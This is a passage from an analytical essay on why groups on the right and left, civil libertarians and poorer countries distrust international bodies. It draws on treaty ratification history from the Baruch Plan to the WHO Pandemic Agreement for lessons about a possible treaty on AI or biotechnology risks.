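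After 2020 the suspicion moved to the World Economic Forum (WEF), a Swiss foundation rather than an intergovernmental organisation. Large companies finance it, and it holds the annual meeting at Davos. The WEF launched a programme for pandemic recovery called the Great Reset. The proposals were vague and mostly familiar, such as greener investment, but many people online took them as proof that an elite had planned the pandemic to seize property and end political freedom. They often quoted the line "You'll own nothing, and you'll be happy" from a 2016 WEF video. The line came from a scenario by the Danish politician Ida Auken, who has said she was describing a possible future and not one she wanted.

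The WEF cannot make anyone obey it, but it is unelected, and companies that pay for membership get regular access to ministers. When it signed a partnership agreement with the UN in 2019, several hundred civil-society organisations, many of them on the left, protested that the agreement gave corporations too much influence.

The protests against 15-minute cities began with a local policy that no treaty or international body required. The phrase comes from the Sorbonne professor Carlos Moreno and describes a neighbourhood where people can reach shops, schools and doctors within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. In Oxford, the county council approved a trial of cameras on six roads, with fines for drivers who passed at certain hours without a permit. Cameras and permits are reasonable things to protest about, though drivers could still reach every part of the city by the ring road. About 2,000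 people demonstrated in Oxford in February 2023. Many of them believed that the authorities were going to confine residents to their own districts, which seemed more plausible so soon after the lockdowns.

### The left

In late 1999 tens of thousands of protesters, including trade unionists, environmentalists and anti-capitalist youth groups, disrupted a ministerial meeting of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Seattle. According to *Contested World Order* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2018), they chanted "no globalization without representation!", and the union president Jay Mazur declared an end to the era of trade negotiations by "sheltered elites" behind closed doors. The protesters feared that governments competing for mobile capital would weaken unions and lower environmental standards.

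Some protesters against the World Trade Organization (WTO) dressed as sea turtles, in reference to a 1998 ruling by its appeal judges against an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing boats did not protect turtles. Campaigners concluded from the ruling that the WTO could strike down environmental laws. It can authorise other members to retaliate with tariffs, but it cannot strike down laws. The judges accepted the aim of protecting turtles and objected to the way the United States treated some countries worse than others. The United States changed how it applied the ban and won a later round of the case in 2001. The protesters had a stronger argument about priorities, because trade rules carried penalties and most international rules on labour and the environment did not.

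Structural adjustment was an older grievance. From the 1980s the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank lent money to indebted countries on condition that they cut public spending, sold state companies and opened their markets. Voters in those countries could not remove the conditions by changing their government. The lenders also made serious mistakes. In 2013, for example, IMF staff admitted that the Fund had been far too optimistic about how the Greek economy would cope with austerity. Some campaigners alleged that the lenders meant to keep poor countries poor, but there is much less evidence for that than for error and the influence of creditors.

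Many trade and investment treaties also let a foreign company sue a government before a panel of private arbitrators. The tobacco company Philip Morris used such treaties to challenge cigarette-packaging laws in Australia and Uruguay, and lost both cases. These tribunals usually award money and cannot repeal a law, although some opponents claimed they could. But domestic companies don't have the same right to sue, and a case can cost millions to defend, so a small country may abandon a regulation rather than risk the expense. Governments have become warier of these treaties too. *The Backlash Against Globalization* (Walter, 2021) reports that in 2017 and 2019 states terminated more investment agreements than they signed.

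Hooghe and colleagues argue that the left objects to what international organisations do, while radical nationalists reject international authority in principle. Left-wing critics of the European Union wanted tighter EU regulation of banks, a larger EU budget and a stronger European Parliament. Latin American opponents of a US-backed free trade area wanted to deepen their own regional organisations. Both groups mostly wanted more international authority, with different aims and more public control. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because the left's coalition also included a fringe of anarchists, but it holds for the unions and parties that influence ratification.

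### Civil libertarians

In June 2013 journalists published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Three months earlier James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. The documents also showed how much intelligence the United States shared with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

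The government's phone programme recorded numbers, times and durations, which can reveal a lot about someone's life. It did not record conversations, though some people concluded that the government was listening to every call. Still, civil libertarians have a well-documented reason to doubt officials who promise that a monitoring system will stay within its limits, since outsiders learned what this one did only because a contractor broke the law.

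Digital identity and central-bank digital currency (electronic money that a central bank issues directly to the public) extend the worry to everyday life. If people need a digital identity for work, travel and benefits, the system can record all three, and anyone it fails to recognise may lose services they depend on. A digital currency could let the authorities see or block individual payments, depending on its design. Opponents often quote Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, who said in 2020 that central banks would have "absolute control on the rules" for using such money. In January 2025 President Trump banned federal agencies from creating a central-bank digital currency.

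National governments and central banks have mostly run their digital currency projects separately, and some have shelved them, so the claim that a global authority is about to impose a single system and cut off dissenters is false. A government also doesn't need a new currency to cut off its opponents. In 2022 Canada used emergency powers to have ordinary banks freeze the accounts of people involved in truckers' protests, and a federal court later ruled that the government had been wrong to invoke them.

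### Poorer countries

Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America mostly object to how unequally power is distributed within international organisations, and seldom to the organisations themselves. No African or Latin American state has a permanent seat on the Security Council. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the IMF, enough to block any decision that needs an 85 per cent majority. Britain has more IMF votes than India, whose population is about twenty times larger. An American has always led the World Bank and a European has always led the IMF.

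The pandemic strengthened the complaint. Rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine supply, and some ordered enough to vaccinate their people several times over. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and related rights on covid products. In June 2022, its members agreed only to a much narrower measure.

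Indian officials have called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty "nuclear apartheid" because it recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids all its other members to acquire the weapons. Supporters reply that the treaty has kept the number of nuclear states low, which makes everyone safer, and that the five promised to negotiate disarmament. The five still have their weapons more than half a century later, so governments that want to develop AI or biotechnology have reason to be wary of a similar bargain.

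False claims have grown out of real abuses here too. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, Pfizer tested an experimental antibiotic on children in Kano, in northern Nigeria, and families said nobody had properly asked for their consent. In 2003 several northern states, including Kano, suspended polio vaccination because of rumours that Western countries had added HIV or sterilising drugs to the vaccine. The rumours were false, and polio spread from Nigeria to countries that had been free of it. In Pakistan, the CIA used a sham vaccination campaign in 2011 to look for Osama bin Laden, which gave the Taliban an excuse to attack genuine vaccinators. Anyone who proposes international inspectors for biological laboratories should expect people to remember such cases.

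### Which agreements each group would reject

Campaigners rarely specify which treaties they would accept, so the table infers this from their complaints.

| Objectors | Likely to reject | Many could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist and religious right | International officials with authority over citizens; declarations that change domestic policy without a vote | Reciprocal agreements between states, with legislative approval and a right to leave |
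| Left | Treaties negotiated in secret or written to suit companies | A strong international regulator with public proceedings |
| Civil libertarians | Bulk collection of data about individuals | Inspection of specific facilities under published rules, with oversight by courts |
| Poorer countries | Bans that let the leading states keep what others may not develop | Limits that apply to everyone, with a real vote and shared benefits |

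Some of these demands conflict. A regulator strong enough for the left would alarm nationalists, and giving poorer countries more votes would reduce American influence, which the John Birch Society fears. Inspecting a few large facilities under the same rules for every state would offend fewer people than most alternatives, but it would not satisfy people who reject any obligation to an international body, because every treaty involves some commitment. McManus (2014), then the society's president, objected to NATO as well as the UN because treaty commitments could draw the United States into other countries' wars.

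### Why the objections gained influence

Walter finds little evidence for the common explanation that the public turned against globalisation. She compared surveys from 15 countries in 1995, 2003 and 2013 and found no clear trend. Support for letting international organisations enforce solutions had fallen but was still high. People had become more doubtful about the benefits of free trade but also less keen to limit imports.

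Political behaviour changed much more. Radical-right and Eurosceptic parties in 37 mostly Western countries have increased their share of the vote since the 1990s. In the 2010s, half of all referendums on international cooperation went against it. Walter attributes this to politicisation, meaning that parties began to campaign on attitudes many voters already had. Party manifestos in 56 countries used to contain far more positive than negative statements about globalisation, but by the 2010s the two were about equal.

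Researchers disagree about where the underlying discontent came from. One explanation is economic loss. Radical-right parties do better in regions that face more competition from Chinese imports, and such regions of Britain were more likely to vote to leave the EU. IZA World of Labor's *Populism and the skill content of globalization* adds that right-wing populism rises with low-skill globalisation and falls with high-skill globalisation. But Walter notes that within regions exposed to import competition, unemployed people and manual workers are no more likely than their better-protected neighbours to vote for nationalist parties. People may be responding to what has happened to their town rather than to their own finances. Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021), in *The Backlash of Globalization*, find that technological change and austerity are also economic causes, and that immigration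 and cultural concerns matter too.

Another explanation is cultural. In *Cultural Backlash*, Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued that as societies became more liberal, older and more conservative people felt they were losing their majority and turned to authoritarian parties. Schäfer (2022), in *Cultural Backlash?*, found little empirical support for this theory, though he adds that his criticism does not invalidate cultural explanations in general. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks offer an explanation that does not depend on a conflict between generations. In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), they argue that people judge international authority by whether it solves problems efficiently, by who gains and loses, and by whether it fits their sense of who "we" are. Specialists can settle questions of efficiency quietly, but once parties take an issue into elections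 and referendums, public opinion becomes decisive and identity matters much more. Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Is liberal intergovernmentalism regressive*, say it makes little sense to confine such a theory to Europe.

Economic and cultural causes are hard to separate. *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (Rodrik, 2021) finds that economic shocks from globalisation often fuel populism through culture and identity. Walter thinks trying to choose between economic and cultural explanations is unproductive, partly because surveys measure people's values much more precisely than their economic interests.

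Neither explanation shows why unhappy voters would blame international organisations in particular. Kreuder-Sonnen and Rittberger (2020) make this point about the wider international order, arguing that losing a job or disliking cultural change might lead someone to oppose a policy, but not necessarily the whole system that produced it. Zürn's answer, in *A Theory of Global Governance* (2018) and his later reply to critics, is that international bodies gained much more power after 1990 but continued to justify it by expertise. Courts, central banks and international organisations took over decisions from parliaments, where ordinary voters had some influence. People with little education felt especially excluded, and nationalists could tell them, with some justification, that unelected experts were making the decisions.

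Zürn's explanation fits the evidence on timing and choice of target better than the others do, but it doesn't cover everything. Welch was attacking the UN in 1960, long before the growth in authority Zürn describes, and Agenda 21 and the WEF had no authority over anyone. A small group would probably have opposed international organisations whatever those organisations did. The growth of international authority helps explain why that group later found a larger audience. Zürn himself thinks dissenters' influence depends on the resources they can mobilise, not on how good their reasons are.

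The explanations suggest different remedies for a treaty on existential risks. If economic loss is the main cause, a treaty that eliminates few jobs should meet little resistance, and governments could compensate the people who lose them. If identity matters most, compensation would help less, and resistance would depend heavily on whether the inspectors seem like foreigners giving orders. If the problem is unaccountable authority, negotiators could reduce it by giving parliaments a vote, publishing inspectors' reports and allowing appeals. These accountability measures are the easiest of the remedies to write into a treaty and would address many of the accurate complaints from both the left and the right, so they seem worth trying even if Zürn is only partly correct.

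### Whether conspiracy belief has risen

*Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) repeated old survey questions word for word to test the common assumption that the false claims are spreading. It covered 46 conspiracy theories and related pieces of misinformation in the United States, over periods from seven months to 55 years. Belief rose significantly in seven cases, fell in 17 and did not change significantly in the other 22.

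Several of their questions concern world government or international elites.

| Claim | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| A single group secretly controls events and rules the world | 35% (March 2020) | 35% (October 2020) |
| George Soros has a hidden plot to put the world under his control | 19% (2011) | 26% (2021) |
| The Rothschild family controls governments and wars | 29% (2020) | 26% (2021) |
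| Corrupt scientists and politicians invented climate change | 19% (2019) | 19% (2020) |
| Coronavirus is a means of installing tracking devices in people's bodies | 18% (2020) | 12% (2021) |

Only the belief about Soros increased, and that comparison covers the longest period of the five. The others cover 15 months or less, so they could easily miss a slow rise. In surveys from 2012 to 2020, Uscinski and colleagues also asked which groups were likely to "work in secret against the rest of us", and the share who chose international organisations such as the UN fell on average. In six European countries, belief rose significantly between 2016 and 2018 in only one of 35 comparisons, Holocaust denial in Sweden.

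These findings call for caution, partly because some of the largest falls in belief concern events that people had stopped thinking about, such as the O.J. Simpson case. Uscinski and colleagues acknowledge that the most suspicious people may have become less willing to answer surveys. However, they found no sign of this in a separate measure of general conspiracy thinking, which did not rise between 2012 and 2021. Most of the data come from the United States.

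Later evidence does not settle whether such beliefs have become more common since 2021. Change Research's *Beyond the Fringe*, a survey of 1,590 registered American voters in August 2025, found that 55 per cent believed in a "Deep State" that undermines elected officials and 34 per cent thought climate change was a hoax created to control the economy. Both figures are higher than those of Uscinski and colleagues, who found 44 per cent for the Deep State in 2021, but the surveys used different wording and sampled different populations. In the Change Research survey, 23 per cent also said that the Earth is flat, which suggests that quite a few respondents were careless or joking.

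Individuals do not often change their minds either. *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories* followed 498 Australians and New Zealanders for six months in 2021, during intense argument about vaccines and lockdowns. Differences between people accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in belief, and changes in the same person's answers from month to month accounted for only about 9 per cent.

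A treaty's supporters can therefore expect a large minority to suspect a secret plan from the start, and a ratification campaign is unlikely to change many of those people's minds. That minority's influence depends largely on whether prominent politicians appeal to it. Uscinski and colleagues did not measure how often politicians use conspiracy theories, and they warn against using their results to excuse politicians who do.

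## Treaties that domestic opposition defeated or failed to defeat

Organised suspicion of international bodies is about as old as the UN, so if it often stops treaties, there should be many examples since 1945. The first proposal to consider was more ambitious than most current proposals for AI.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a new UN commission with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. He based it on a report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had largely drafted for the State Department. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the original scheme would have given an international authority ownership and control of every "dangerous" part of the nuclear fuel cycle, including all uranium mining and enrichment.

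Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) describes how Baruch toughened the American terms for international control of atomic energy. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters, punish violators swiftly and leave more of the industry in private hands. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have let the United States learn how much uranium the Soviet Union had and then walk away. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

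The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months and each state would punish its own violators. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and none against, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstention was widely understood as a veto, and no treaty reached the US Senate.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined". After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because they doubted that smaller post-war forces could defend Europe without it, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better terms might not have saved the plan, because inspections thorough enough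 to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

American opinion affected the talks but did not decide them. In late 1945 domestic pressure led President Harry Truman to commit himself to international control before his Secretary of State had tried to get anything in return. In February 1946 reports of Soviet atomic spies increased public support for secrecy. Truman then appointed Baruch, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable, and soon regretted the choice. Baruch repeatedly told Americans that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise on it. Worry about domestic opposition therefore probably made the American terms worse, though Stalin would almost certainly have rejected milder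 ones.

### What Americans thought of world government

Americans were not generally hostile to international authority at the time. In June 1945 over 80 per cent wanted to join the UN, and in July only 3 per cent opposed ratifying its Charter, according to Seton Hall University's *The Context for UNA-USA Programs and Activities*. The Senate approved the Charter that month by 89 votes to 2.

The National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947) collected polls on much bolder ideas.

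| Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|
| Make the UN a world government that controls all armed forces, including America's (August 1946) | 54% |
| Replace the army and navy with a share in a world police force, if every other country does the same (August 1946) | 52% |
| Hand military secrets to a world organisation and allow continuous inspection, if every other country does the same (August 1946) | 47% |
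| Admit international atomic inspectors, even if other countries learn how America makes its bombs (spring 1946) | 39% |
| Start planning a world government, instead of relying on the UN or on separate alliances (March 1947) | 17% |

The Center commented that majorities for the disarmament and world police force proposals shrank as the terms became more specific. The last row shows instead that many people who would say yes to a world government preferred the existing UN when a pollster offered them both.

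By contrast, a more detailed survey in the summer of 1946 found that people "overwhelmingly" opposed giving the UN control of the bomb, which most of them took to mean giving the secret away to foreigners (Eberhart 1947). A third could not say even roughly what the UN was for. The polls that found support for control were usually about a rule for every country, while Eberhart's question seemed to be about Americans giving up something only they had. Half of her respondents were not at all worried about the bomb, and several told interviewers that worrying was the government's job. Because opinion depended so much on the question, it was probably too weak to save or defeat the Baruch Plan.

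The movement for world government kept growing for a while after the plan failed. Yoder's *The United World Federalists* describes its main American organisation, which five smaller groups formed in February 1947. A Roper poll in 1948 found that 63 per cent of Americans favoured turning the UN into a strong federation. By then 16 state legislatures had passed resolutions supporting world federation. That autumn Connecticut approved the idea in a referendum by 130,548 votes to 11,467, though only about one in six of the state's presidential voters that day took part. In 1949 the federalists persuaded 22 senators and more than 100 members of the House to sponsor a resolution that would have made world federation a goal of American foreign policy.

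Almost all of this support disappeared within a few years. In 1950 the Veterans of Foreign Wars and several women's patriotic societies told a Senate committee that the federalists were subversive. State legislatures began to rescind their resolutions. The organisation's membership fell from about 40,000 in 1951 to 17,000 in 1956.

Yoder blames the federalists' timidity, because they answered the attacks by insisting that they were anti-communist. The Cold War seems a better explanation. By March 1947, 65 per cent of Americans believed that at least one country wanted to dominate the world, and most of those who named one named Russia. That year, 72 per cent thought the split with Russia would harm the UN, according to Gallup's *Five Grievances Against Russia*. The Korean War began in 1950. But distrust of Russia was already widespread when Roper's poll found a 63 per cent majority, so the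 patriotic societies probably made a difference too, since the majority they faced was large but not very interested.

### The Bricker Amendment

In the early 1950s, opponents of international authority tried to change the Constitution. John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed an amendment under which no treaty could override citizens' rights or change domestic law unless Congress passed separate legislation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Bricker Amendment*, 63 other senators co-sponsored the January 1953 version. The American Bar Association helped to write it, the American Legion and the American Medical Association supported it, and the Vigilant Women for the Bricker Amendment collected more than half a million signatures.

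Supporters of the Bricker Amendment pointed to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Supreme Court had let Congress use a treaty with Canada to protect migratory birds after lower courts had struck down similar laws passed without one. They argued that if a treaty could enlarge the powers of Congress in this way, the UN's new human rights treaties could override the Bill of Rights and lead to one-world government. Many southern supporters specifically feared that the treaties would force the United States to end racial segregation. Some campaigners wanted to go further than Bricker. Attorney General Herbert Brownell told senators in a Department of Justice statement (1953) that one group behind the proposals wanted to bar treaties from "domestic" matters altogether.

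President Dwight Eisenhower opposed the Bricker Amendment, although 45 of the 48 Republican senators had co-sponsored it. In *Bricker Amendment*, a note to the president, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reported that the Democratic leader, Lyndon Johnson, was confident of defeating it as long as Eisenhower did not give in. On 26 February 1954 the Senate rejected Bricker's text by 50 votes to 42. It then voted 60 to 31 for a milder substitute by Walter George, a Democrat from Georgia, which left the substitute one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, whom Johnson's aides had fetched from his office, cast the deciding vote against it.

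The two-thirds rule usually helps opponents of treaties, but here it helped supporters. A determined president and one skilled party leader mattered more than the petitions. The campaign faded quickly after the vote, partly because the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools three months later gave segregationists a more urgent fight.

But Bricker got part of what he wanted. In April 1953, while his amendment was before the Senate, Dulles announced that the administration would not join the UN's planned human rights covenants. Truman had signed the Genocide Convention in 1948, but the Senate did not approve it until 1986, when the vote was 83 to 11.

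### Two rejections and a treaty that never reached a vote

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. President Bill Clinton signed it in 1996, and polls in 1999 found that about four in five Americans supported it. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour.

The opposition came mostly from inside the Senate. Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had quietly collected enough promises to defeat the treaty before its supporters knew there would be a vote. Democrats had demanded a vote for two years and accepted when the Republican leaders suddenly offered one, but then discovered that they would lose. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few conservatives would not agree to one. The Senate had tried Clinton on impeachment charges eight months earlier, and many Republicans did not want to give him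 a success.

Opponents argued that monitors might miss small explosions, allowing other countries to cheat, and that the United States might one day need tests to check its own ageing weapons. Few argued that the treaty would give foreigners power over Americans. Stronger inspections would have addressed at least the concern about cheating.

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is a much better example of distrust of the UN. On 4 December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for it, five votes short of the required two-thirds. The Home School Legal Defense Association and the former senator Rick Santorum had led a campaign against it, and homeschooling parents made a large number of calls to Senate offices. They feared that a UN committee would overrule them about what was best for a disabled child.

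The committee can only review reports and make recommendations. Supporters had also written into the Senate's resolution that American courts could not enforce the treaty directly. These limits made little difference to the opposition. Some of the parents probably did not trust the assurance, and some senators had other reasons. In September, 36 Republicans had signed a letter opposing a vote on any treaty before the new Congress met. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled by a war wound, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to show his support, but only eight Republicans voted yes.

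Earlier in 2012, supporters of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had given up on ratification without a vote, after 34 Republican senators said they would oppose it. The US Navy, the Chamber of Commerce and the oil industry all wanted the treaty. Opponents objected mainly to the international authority that licenses deep-seabed mining and can collect payments from it.

### The Global Compact for Migration

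A non-binding agreement can provoke as much anger as a treaty, as Agenda 21 had shown. The Global Compact for Migration, which most UN members adopted in December 2018, has no legal force and reaffirms each state's right to set its own immigration policy. The United States had left the negotiations a year earlier. The other governments finished the text in July 2018 with very little public attention.

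That autumn, far-right activists in Europe, including the Austrian Martin Sellner, campaigned online against the compact, claiming it would create a right to migrate. Austria, whose governing coalition included the far-right Freedom Party, announced that it would not join, and several other governments followed. In Belgium, parliament voted 106 to 36 to support the compact, but the largest party in the coalition then left the government over it, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

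The UN General Assembly endorsed the Global Compact for Migration by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Israel, Poland and the United States voted against it. American diplomats argued that the UN was promoting global governance at the expense of states' right to control immigration. Other critics expected courts to treat the compact as evidence of what the law requires, as judges occasionally do with non-binding documents. Opposition did not stop the compact, and most of the states that stayed out had governments that already wanted less immigration.

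### Agreements that passed

The Senate approved the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1969 by 83 votes to 15. The treaty required very little of the United States, which kept its weapons and did not have to admit inspectors. Ratification was harder in West Germany and Japan, where industry worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and that American competitors would escape inspection. President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors. West Germany still took until 1975 to ratify, and Japan until 1976.

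The US Senate voted 83 to 0 in March 1988 to approve the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some members of Ronald Reagan's administration had opposed strict limits, but American producers had come to favour international rules. The United States had banned the chemicals in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and producers expected more domestic regulation, which would hurt them less if foreign competitors also faced limits. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 they had a fund to help them pay for it. Every UN member eventually joined.

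The Chemical Weapons Convention is a harder test of whether a treaty can survive distrust, because it lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. He and his allies argued that inspectors would search American businesses without warrants and steal trade secrets, and that countries such as Iran would cheat. In 1996 supporters postponed a vote after Bob Dole, then running for president, raised objections. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, with Republicans voting 29 to 26 in favour.

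By then much had changed in the treaty's favour. Reagan's administration had begun serious negotiations and George H. W. Bush had signed the treaty, so Republicans could regard it as partly their own. The chemical manufacturers' association lobbied for it, and Dole endorsed it the day before the vote. The Senate also attached 28 conditions, including one that kept samples from American sites inside the country and one about search warrants. These met several of the critics' specific complaints but somewhat weakened the inspections, because other countries could claim the same exceptions.

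New START, an agreement with Russia to limit long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The Senate approved it in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with thirteen Republicans in favour. A CNN poll the month before had found that 73 per cent of Americans supported it. Kyl opposed this treaty too, and critics argued that it would restrict American missile defences. But Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, championed it, several Republican former secretaries of state endorsed it, and President Barack Obama promised to spend more than $80 billion on the nuclear weapons complex over ten years.

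### What separated the successes from the failures

None of these treaties failed because a majority of the public was known to oppose it. The test ban and New START had similar levels of support in the polls, but the test ban lost by a wide margin and New START passed. The treaties that failed were also not the most intrusive ones.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Inspectors on American sites | What the United States would have lost by staying out |
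|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1969) | 83–15 | Not required | Its best means of keeping other countries from getting the bomb |
| Montreal Protocol (1988) | 83–0 | None | Limits on foreign producers; some trade with members |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 74–26 | Yes | A say in running the inspections; some chemical exports |
| Test Ban Treaty (1999) | 48–51 | Possible after a suspected test | Little at once |
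| New START (2010) | 71–26 | Yes, by Russia | Inspections inside Russia |
| Disabilities Convention (2012) | 61–38 | None | Little, because American law already gave similar rights |

The last column fits the results better than any other in the table. As Putnam's model would predict, opponents won much more easily when having no deal seemed to do no harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention was going to take effect five days after the Senate vote, whatever the result, and its members would then restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. New START's predecessor had expired a year earlier, so American inspectors had already left Russia. The test ban, by contrast, could not take effect until 44 named states had ratified it, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and could continue to refrain without the treaty. The Law of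 the Sea also fits, because the United States already followed most of the convention as customary law.

Industry support helped the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but business also backed the Law of the Sea Convention, which the Senate has not approved. A respected Republican sponsor was probably necessary in 1997 and 2010, when Democrats were far short of two-thirds, but Dole's support was not enough to pass the Disabilities Convention. Reciprocal inspections helped with senators who expected Russia to cheat but did nothing to reassure parents who feared a UN committee. Low public attention helped the Montreal Protocol, but it also let Kyl gather votes against the Test Ban Treaty unnoticed and left the Migration Compact without defenders when the campaign against it began.

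This explanation was fitted to six votes after the event and could easily be wrong. If it is right, it is a reason to prefer treaties that take effect before every important state has joined and that penalise states for staying out.

### Leaving

A state that has ratified a treaty may withdraw from it, and in the United States withdrawing is much easier than joining. Presidents have ended several treaties without asking the Senate. When senators challenged one such decision in 1979, the Supreme Court declined to rule on it.

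On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that many of them promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" that conflict with American sovereignty. It also complained that they wasted taxpayers' money. Trump had already begun withdrawing the country from the Paris climate agreement, pulled it out of the UN Human Rights Council and rejected an international deal on taxing companies.

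*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists 31 UN bodies and 35 others. The most important is probably the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty the Senate approved in 1992. The list also includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, and the UN's register of arms transfers. For the UN bodies, "withdrawal" means that American agencies stop participating in or funding them, as far as the law permits.

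Sovereignty cannot be the whole explanation. The International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway laboratories seem to have posed little threat to it, and cost or indifference seems likelier in those cases. The list omits the nuclear and chemical inspection bodies, which have far more power to intrude, although the review is continuing, according to the order. No legislature or electorate voted on the decision, which reflects the views of a president and his party and shows how quickly they can undo commitments that took years to negotiate.

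Other withdrawals had different causes. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they wanted mines in case it invaded. They had no quarrel with any international body. Britain's departure from the European Union is the clearest case of voters ending an international commitment. In 2016, 51.9 per cent chose to leave, and many gave sovereignty as a main reason. But the EU makes laws that apply directly inside its member countries, and no arms inspectorate does that.

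### Limits of the record

These cases are few, and most come from the United States, which has unusual rules for approving treaties. In a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority, so parliament seldom rejects a treaty that ministers have signed. Opposition is more likely to appear in a referendum or, as in Belgium, inside the governing coalition. French and Dutch voters rejected a constitution for the EU in 2005. Governments then put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which only Ireland submitted to a referendum. Irish voters rejected it in 2008 and approved it in 2009. The American cases are therefore weak evidence of how such countries would treat an agreement on AI or biotechnology, and no evidence of how China would.

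The largest gap in the evidence is treaties that governments weakened or abandoned before domestic opposition could defeat them. In July 1997 the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or seriously harmed the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. In 2015, in the last hours of the Paris climate talks, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emission targets, because a binding target could have required the Senate's consent. These episodes are on record because negotiations were already under way, but there may be no record of ideas that officials dropped before any talks began.

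## Lockdowns and the WHO Pandemic Agreement

Negotiators on the WHO Pandemic Agreement published drafts during the talks, so outsiders can see some of what governments removed before any parliament voted. The talks began while many people were still angry about lockdowns, vaccine mandates or vaccine hoarding.

In March 2021 more than twenty national leaders, including Boris Johnson, Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel, called for a treaty on pandemics. That December the WHO's 194 member states agreed to negotiate one, according to Taylor's *WHO pandemic treaty*, a 2024 news report in the BMJ. They missed their May 2024 deadline and took another year. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for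 WHO*. The full Assembly adopted it the next day.

States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies make from them. Governments left this annex to be finished after they adopted the agreement. It was still unfinished at the start of December 2026, so no state had ratified the agreement and it was not in force.

### What the agreement would require

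The agreement is a binding treaty without inspectors. Most duties in the text that the WHO (2025) adopted have a qualification that gives governments a lot of discretion.

| Subject | What each party would have to do | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and surveillance | Carry out a national plan that covers human and animal disease, vaccination and laboratory safety | Subject to national law and available resources |
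| Health systems | Maintain them and assess its own readiness for a pandemic | Within its means; the WHO helps only on request |
| Publicly funded research | Have a policy on grant terms that promote fair access to the resulting products | The state chooses the terms |
| Technology transfer | Promote the sharing of know-how with manufacturers in poorer countries | Only "as mutually agreed", which the text defines as willingly undertaken |
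| Vaccine purchases | Consider setting some aside for countries in need | The duty is only to consider it |
| Reporting | Report periodically on what it has done | The body that reviews the reports can only make non-binding recommendations |

Article 22 of the agreement provides that nothing in it gives the WHO's staff or Director-General "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Nor does the agreement allow them to make a country admit or turn away travellers, require vaccination, testing or treatment, or "implement lockdowns".

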